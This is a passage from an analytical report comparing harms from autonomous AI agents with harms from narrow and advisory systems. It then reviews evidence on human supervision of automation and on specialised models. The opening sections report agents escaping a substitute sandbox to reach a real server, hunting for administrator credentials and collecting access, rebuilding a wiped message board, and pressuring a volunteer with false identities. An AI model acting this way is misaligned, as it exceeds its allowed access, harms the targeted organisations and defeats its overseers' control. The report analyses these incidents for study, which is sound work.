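*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account by AndreyEx, reports that the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents respond to an impossible task. In October, it asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist but supposedly came from a benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private records.

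In response, Epoch set up a test address and a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and reconnected to it. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Few users would give an agent such instructions, but nobody had told these agents to hack anything.

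Agents have also done damage in ordinary work. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026) cites cases in which agents in commercial use mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. In November, TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* described a coding assistant that a quality engineer had asked to examine proposed software changes. Over three weeks and ten sessions, it repeatedly sent a file containing company passwords to an outside AI service. The project's instructions had directed the assistant to that file for a different credential. The finding comes from NordLayer, which sells security products.

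### What caused the agents' behaviour

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave one of the more alarming interpretations. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* (2026), he said that AI systems now have "goals on their own that they can actively go out and pursue". He granted that the Hugging Face incident had not done enormous harm, but called it a "canary in the coal mine".

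Tegmark spoke within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, and the later reports support only a weak version of his claim. There is plenty of evidence that agents adopt intermediate goals, such as stealing a password, because these seem useful for the task, but very little that they pursue goals unrelated to it. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own in any of its runs, and AISI thinks its agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to finish the exercise.

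In OpenAI's transcripts, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access for the group. This is roughly what one would expect from Bengio and colleagues' argument, since access and resources help with almost any goal. This behavior could be dangerous even if nobody would describe the goal as the agent's own.

Another explanation, which Acemoglu shares, is that training rewarded the wrong things. OpenAI has direct evidence of this from a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. Hard tasks then made the behaviour worse. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed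 on the message board. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI, puts more weight on poor security, combining the training explanation with a badly secured sandbox, almost unlimited computing budgets and the decision to disable standard safeguards. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to do what people intend. The facts mostly fit this conclusion, although it is convenient for the company. Its models had false information about where they were and used basic techniques against weakly protected systems. The explanation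 works less well for Opus 4.7, which continued after it recognised that its target was real.

The essay also claims that every high-profile incident involved models in training and took place in settings designed to test their limits. The claim about settings is largely right for the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. But Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were finished models without some of their safeguards, and the incidents Stein cites, involving lost databases and patient records, happened in commercial use.

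*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026, with Nobel Suhendra) offers a more philosophical explanation. Archer and Suhendra argue that a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense, while language models can only extend a story already under way, so the incidents show the limits of their generality. This fits the agents that spent days trying to trick a check that did not exist, but it does not explain as well why other agents left the message board, or why the research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. The essay's defenders could reply that these models were applying a rule from their training rather than reconsidering the plan. The dispute would then be about what counts as reflection, which matters less for safety than whether the agent stops.

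These explanations are mostly compatible, but they lead to different remedies. A better sandbox would fix most of the problem if poor security was the main cause, but if training was the cause, it would contain the behaviour without changing what the model tends to do. OpenAI has acted on both explanations. It is strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring and adding training that rewards agents for stopping safely, and it paused some training while it made changes.

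The incidents are also relevant to the idea of a restricted application. Every ExploitGym agent had a small, well-defined task, but the model doing it was general. Once the isolation failed, the assigned task did little to limit what the model tried. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the hidden information.

### Harm from narrow systems

An autonomous system with a narrow scope can cause the same kind of damage. In October a tool called ARTEX, built to search for security weaknesses, broke into the American technology company WorkOS while a security researcher was testing the tool. ARTEX took customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and parts of sales and support conversations, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. WorkOS had left an old internal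 application open to the internet. It noticed the activity five days after the first confirmed access, when the mass download had finished.

The researcher came forward, said it was an accident and told WorkOS that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has publicly explained how it left its test environment. ARTEX, which specialised in breaking into computers, belongs in the narrow, autonomous cell of the table, with the robotaxi.

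The largest cases come from government benefits, and they involved much less AI than people tend to assume. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income benefit recipients had declared with their annual tax records. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The scheme would then treat the benefits as overpaid and demand money back.

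The Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. A Royal Commission condemned the scheme in 2023, after hearing from families whose relatives had taken their own lives. The scheme's calculation was simple division and used no machine learning.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more AI, but still not much. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed each high-scoring application but received no explanation of the score.

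That model was nominally a narrow assistive system, since it only selected which applications a person would check. Much of the harm came from the rules that officials then applied, including to families no algorithm had selected. A small paperwork error could cost a family its entire benefit for the year. Better software would not have fixed these rules, though the model did affect which families were harmed by them.

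A different risk with scientific design tools is that users will deliberately misuse them. In 2022, researchers at a small drug-discovery company reported that a model for designing medicines could also be made to propose highly toxic compounds. The researchers did not make any of the compounds, so the harm was only potential, but the case shows that a specialised model with no autonomy can be dangerous when misused.

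### Harm from systems that only advise

Some of the most serious allegations against AI companies concern chatbots, which are general systems but only give advice in ordinary conversation. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. That October, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT harms or helps.

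Chatbots can also change people's minds, and experiments have found that a conversation with one can shift political opinions. This is not always harmful, since the chatbot may be right, but a fraudster or propagandist could use the same ability. Because a chatbot needs only conversation to persuade people, limiting the actions it can take gives little protection.

Aguirre thinks people can probably manage Tool AI, but lists its risks in *Keep The Future Human*. One is that tools give dangerous abilities to people who could not otherwise get them. Somebody who wanted chemical weapons would today have to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and obedient AI system could remove all three obstacles. Users can strip the safety measures out of models released for anyone to modify, so Aguirre wants strict limits on which powerful models companies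 may release this way.

His list also includes machines that impersonate people to run scams, create fake sexual images or disrupt public debate. Other items are large-scale job losses and the automation of decisions that software should not make, such as judicial ones. The last is personalised persuasion and addictive content, about which he is noticeably less hopeful because societies have so far failed to control the same commercial pressures on social media.

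Narrow tools could also shift political power without producing anything that looks like an AI incident. A dictator needs many people to watch, police and administer a population, and some of them may refuse. Tools that automated this work would let a smaller group stay in charge. AI might also make wars between major powers more likely, for example by making a country doubt that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Neither risk depends on an AI system that acts autonomously or has general abilities. Both are speculative, and laws against mass surveillance would still help with the first.

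### How the two records compare

| | General autonomous agents in 2026 | Narrow and advisory systems |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Stolen credentials and private data; lost databases; no known deaths | Debt and financial ruin; alleged contributions to suicides |
| Scale | Usually a few organisations per incident, though one leak exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records | About 433,000 people in Robodebt alone |
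| Reversibility | Companies can replace credentials and rebuild servers, but cannot recall copied data | Governments can refund money, often years later, but cannot undo ruined lives |
| Who caused it | Agents took actions that nobody had requested, often after people had removed safeguards | Officials or users chose the purpose, and the software applied it |

Narrower systems have so far done more recorded harm than autonomous agents, in both severity and scale. This is a reason to doubt the version of the risk premise that assumes a system is safe because it is simple and does one job. It is a poor argument against narrow *AI*, because Robodebt would count as AI only under a very loose definition and the Dutch scandal owed a lot to harsh rules.

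Responsibility is also less clear-cut than it appears in the last row. People at OpenAI decided which safeguards to leave off, and people at AISI decided to open the internet connection. But nobody intended an agent to invent false identities and pressure a volunteer programmer, whereas officials in the welfare cases intended the software to issue those demands or flag those families.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

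Incident counts don't show whether autonomous agents or narrower tools are safer, partly because what counts as one incident varies. The break-in at Hugging Face is one incident involving 700 agents. AISI's 19 actions came mainly from a single line of activity by one agent. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, groups Anthropic's three break-ins together under an AI-written summary.

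Incident counts also need to be compared with the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, although Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts and had given its agents internet access. A company could not use either rate to predict how an agent that handles its invoices would behave.

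Outside tests, nobody has a good measure of how much agents are used, which is needed to calculate how often they cause harm. Stein, who works at AISI and Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools that developers had made for agents. He estimates that tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. He based this on downloads and could not observe whether agents called the tools. A rise in incidents over the same period could mean that agents had become more dangerous, or only that people were using them for more consequential work.

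The test conditions bias the record towards bad behaviour. Developers switched off safeguards, set nearly impossible tasks and, in Trajectory Labs' case, ordered the agents never to stop. Undetected incidents bias the record in the opposite direction. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and AISI noticed unusual network traffic rather than the behaviour itself. Companies that have not searched their records have nothing to report. Harm from advisory systems is probably even harder to detect, because a person who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad.

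The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigations to establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Those facts would explain individual incidents, but they would not allow a comparison between general agents and narrow assistive systems, because none of the tests included a narrow system. A useful experiment would give the same model the same tasks under different conditions: with every tool and no supervision, with only the tools for its job, and with a person approving each consequential action. The July tests did not do this because their purpose was to measure hacking ability.

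### Harm per use, total harm and the worst case

Even with perfect records, "less harmful" could mean less harm per use or less harm in total. Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of harm per use and the average size of the harm. In an invented example, doctors use a diagnostic aid a billion times a year and it causes an injury once in 100,000 uses, while people run an autonomous agent a million times a year and it causes a similar injury once in 1,000 runs. The agent is a hundred times as dangerous per use, but the aid injures 10,000 people a year and the agent 1,000. A hospital choosing between two products should care mainly about harm per use, while a health ministry also has to consider the total.

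Neither figure covers the worst-case outcomes that worry Tegmark and Bengio's group. An average hides very rare, very large losses, and a few years of records may not contain any. With scientific design tools, too, one successful misuse could do more harm than an enormous number of useful runs do good. The premise that narrow systems pose less risk therefore needs an exception for specialised models in dangerous fields.

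The 2026 incidents are more informative about the worst case than about average harm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last. That is a personal opinion, and the actual damage was limited. But when OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July and wiped the message board, the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Robodebt's software repeated the same mistake for years, but it could not have tried to get around being switched off.

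## Whether human supervision makes assistive systems safe

Human review did not prevent the Dutch childcare scandal. A human supervisor makes a system safer only by noticing and correcting its mistakes without overruling too many of its correct answers. Researchers have tested how well people do this in factories, hospitals and cars, and the results vary widely by type of work.

### The irony of automation

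In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. She was writing about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and operators stand by for emergencies. Engineers automate such plants partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they still leave operators to watch the computer, take over when it fails, and do the tasks the engineers cannot think how to automate.

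Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills fade when people don't use them. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Experts who have only watched for a long time may perform like beginners again. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, and they lack a feel for what it has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel.

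Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

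Even alert and practised operators would have trouble judging the computer's decisions, and Bainbridge calls judging them "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. Operators can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it may not be good enough to approve one.

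Improving the computer makes these problems worse, because as failures become rarer, operators get less practice and have less reason to pay attention. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had gained through years of manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

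Her argument applies more directly to somebody who watches an AI agent work and occasionally approves a step than to a radiologist who reads every scan with help from software. The radiologist still practises the skill and always has something to look at.

### Supervising AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh had argued in 2025 that people should keep control of agents. The newer paper doesn't withdraw that advice but claims current products make it very hard to follow.

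The user of an agent has to get work done and also supervise the agent. Supervision involves following the agent's plan, its reasoning, its choice of tools and what those tools return, all of which appear faster than anyone can read, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. They also do less of the work that taught them to recognise a bad plan.

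Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Tired users approve whatever reads well, so training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it if the company wants careful approval but measures only whether users approve.

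The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not measure it. Much of their evidence for the wider claim concerns people who use AI to write or think, rather than people who supervise it. This evidence includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity during essay writing.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep track of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to keep track. To the objection that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, they partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and are of little use to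 somebody who has stopped reading them.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will not need supervision. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training on users' preferences is unlikely to produce one, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as is usual in assistive systems.

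The results are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On the measures the experimenters used, people working with AI did clearly better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The result depended on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

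| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule.

A more accurate AI also gives a reviewer fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. Suppose an AI gets 99 cases out of 100 right. A reviewer who catches the one mistake but wrongly overrules two of the correct answers lowers the total to 98. With the same error rates, that reviewer would raise an AI that gets 73 right to more than 98. This is another form of Bainbridge's irony, and it can happen even when reviewers are alert and in practice.

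Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did somewhat better (g = 0.19). The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which supports what Mitchell and colleagues say about explanations.

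These results are limited evidence about safety. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and they measured average performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if they prevent a fatal mistake. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

### Doctors who receive good and bad advice

Trials with doctors show that people can struggle to benefit from a system that is better than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial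 used only six cases and did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

Other experiments have tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting them was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did. Doctors offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3%.

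This is fairly strong evidence of automation bias because the study randomly assigned who received the bad advice. But it had no untrained group and no group that worked without the model, so it does not show that training is useless or that doctors would be better off without the model.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real products are wrong much less often, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic. But experience didn't fully protect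 the readers from being misled by wrong suggestions.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. The study was small and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but it compared the same readers under both conditions, so it is better evidence that the AI caused the drop.

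People have the same weakness with human advisers. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice made doctors less accurate about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Supervision has worked better in some recent trials. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of a medical model's responses contained clinically significant invented details. They usually caught these, and the doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not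 specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Breast screening and colonoscopy

The best evidence for assistive AI comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk in each image and marked suspicious areas. Usually one radiologist read the low-risk images, and two read those with the highest risk.

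Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group screened without it, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which radiologists may have missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This result showed that AI screening was no worse, but not that it was better. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

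The MASAI trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation for the extra cancers, because most were small but invasive. Either way, the trial is much stronger evidence than the small experiments on bad advice, and it tested a system in ordinary use.

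The trial is weaker evidence that every decision needs a human check, because the AI took over part of the second radiologist's role by deciding which images needed another reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a different trial, in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, which still met the trial's standard for being no worse. The radiologist working with AI seems to have helped, but not very much.

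AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of colonoscopies when software highlighted possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether patients were less likely to develop cancer.

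### Whether assistance erodes skill

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors become worse at finding adenomas once they are used to AI. They studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI detection software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

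The rate fell by about a fifth, which is worrying. However, the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. It also followed the doctors for only three months after the software arrived, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than the adenoma rate.

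| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. None of the differences between the first and last phases was statistically significant, so the trial found no lasting loss or gain of skill.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would be only partly reassuring, because a hospital that likes the software will keep it, and its doctors will have to work without it when it fails.

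The Norwegian data is more informative about the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before (95% confidence interval). The Polish study's best estimate was a 31% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma. A loss that large probably didn't persist in Norway, but a smaller one could have. For the inexperienced doctors, almost a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

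Neither study tests Bainbridge's more serious worry about people who never learn to work without the machine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Automated cars can be compared because they do roughly the same job with different amounts of autonomy. With partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. A Waymo robotaxi is also a narrow system, but it drives without constant human supervision.

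The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, said in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and it regards the technology as a convenience. The same year, it rated 14 such systems on how well they kept drivers attentive and prevented misuse, and gave 11 its lowest rating. An earlier IIHS study with MIT suggests that drivers pay less attention as they get used to such systems. After a month with a system that kept the car in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. This is what Bainbridge would have predicted, though the study was small.

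Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. IIHS found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them. With these systems, the person drives and the machine supervises, so the driver stays in practice and the supervision doesn't lapse from boredom.

Waymo's record is also good. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, the company's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. There are several reasons not to set these figures directly against those for partial automation:

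- **Roads.** Waymo drove mostly on city streets in places with mild weather, while people use partial automation largely on motorways. The Waymo researchers adjusted for where their cars drove, but only in comparison with ordinary drivers.
- **Vehicles.** Robotaxis are new, well maintained and full of expensive sensors. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly dealt with this by comparing insurance claims with those for recent human-driven models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.
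- **Reporting.** American regulators require robotaxi companies to report even minor crashes, whereas many human drivers never tell the police about theirs. Researchers have to estimate the missing crashes. Waymo's own staff also led the analysis.
- **Operating limits.** Waymo chooses where its cars go, and a car that gets confused can stop or ask remote staff for advice. Owners of partly automated cars decide for themselves when to switch the system on.

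The mileage is also too small to support strong conclusions about deaths. The United States has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles of average driving.

Even with these problems, the robotaxi evidence counts against the general claim that a system becomes more dangerous as people give up control. An autonomous system can be safer than ordinary human driving if its job is narrow enough and its developers have tested it thoroughly. But a carmaker would not necessarily make partial automation safer by telling drivers to stop watching. Waymo's cars are far more capable than partially automated ones, and the company used human safety drivers for years before removing them. Because the two kinds of car differ in capability as well as autonomy, comparing them can't isolate the effect of supervision.

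### When supervision works

Supervision seems to work best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helped with breast screening and colonoscopy but not with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the area the software has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't cover the cancers the AI failed to mark, because the reader had nothing to check in those cases.

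Reviewers also need knowledge the machine lacks, as the people who identified birds apparently had. An organisation can arrange this by giving the AI only the parts of a job that it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed had divided the work this way in advance. The results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

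Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't influence it. This takes longer, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues would leave routine checks to software, as Doshi and colleagues would, and have the agent group related changes for review. Breaks and shorter shifts would help with fatigue.

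They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this loss of trust. Employers could also track how quickly people approve things and how rarely they disagree, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

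People can preserve their skills by regularly doing the work without AI. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use simulators where that was impractical. Where stopping is safe and inexpensive, she preferred automatic shutdown to hurried human intervention. A robotaxi can often pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

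A reviewer must also be free to reject the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when that work is approved, and removing targets that reward volume. In the AISI incident, the maintainer who rejected the agent's malicious code was not the agent's user and did not need its task to succeed. Many of these remedies come from research on older kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more work on how well they suit agents.

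People who review one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who saw a few of those alerts each week could not have worked out either figure, so someone has to collect the results across all patients and have the authority to withdraw the system.

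## Whether specialised systems are easier to build

Whether narrow systems are easier to build depends on what makes them narrow. A specialised model has to compete with any general model that can do the same job. A restricted application already runs on a general model, so it should be compared with the same model working as an unrestricted agent.

A hospital or a bank choosing between a specialised and a general model needs to know which would give it a working system for less money and effort. Training a specialised model nearly always costs less than training a leading general one, but the hospital or bank would never train the general model itself, because it could rent access to one that already exists.

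### The case for specialised models

AlphaFold shows how well specialisation can work. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and had placed about 170,000 of them in a public database, so DeepMind had plenty of directly relevant data. The objective was clear, because researchers could compare a predicted structure with a measured one. AlphaFold also needed fairly little computation, which DeepMind estimated in 2020 as the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks.

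In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole field should specialise. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the industry's focus on language models. They argue that a system with limited computing power will do better at a task if it doesn't have to use that power for other tasks. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for space in the network or push its weights in opposite directions. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is very unlikely to beat a specialist at either.

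Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. The theorem has little bearing on actual jobs because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern to learn. The jobs people want done have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic and facts about the world, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

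An obvious objection to specialisation is the "bitter lesson" described by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think a protein model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. That distinction is reasonable, though their position paper includes no experiment that tests it.

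Their proposed goal is also less helpful to advocates of narrow AI than the title suggests. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and at useful tasks they can't. Such a system might specialise for each use, but it could learn an enormous range of tasks.

Much smaller specialised models can also be useful. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, researchers trained MacBERT, a language model with 0.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to sort patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. It beat both Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical one. The researchers call the comparison asymmetric because only MacBERT had trained on the hospital's data, and giving the larger models some examples might have narrowed the gap. Still, the task depended on local administrative rules, for which general medical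 knowledge was little help.

MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat much larger general models on medical images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. The most compute-intensive model in that comparison used 500 times as much computing as MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version. However, building MedGemma first required a general model, Gemma 3, which Google then trained further on medical data.

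### General models that overtook specialists

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50.6-billion-parameter language model that the financial data company Bloomberg built to test whether training on good financial data would improve results on financial tasks. The model did better on most of these tasks than three general models, and *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that it also kept its general abilities. But Bloomberg's researchers chose those three models largely because they could get access to them, and stronger general models existed.

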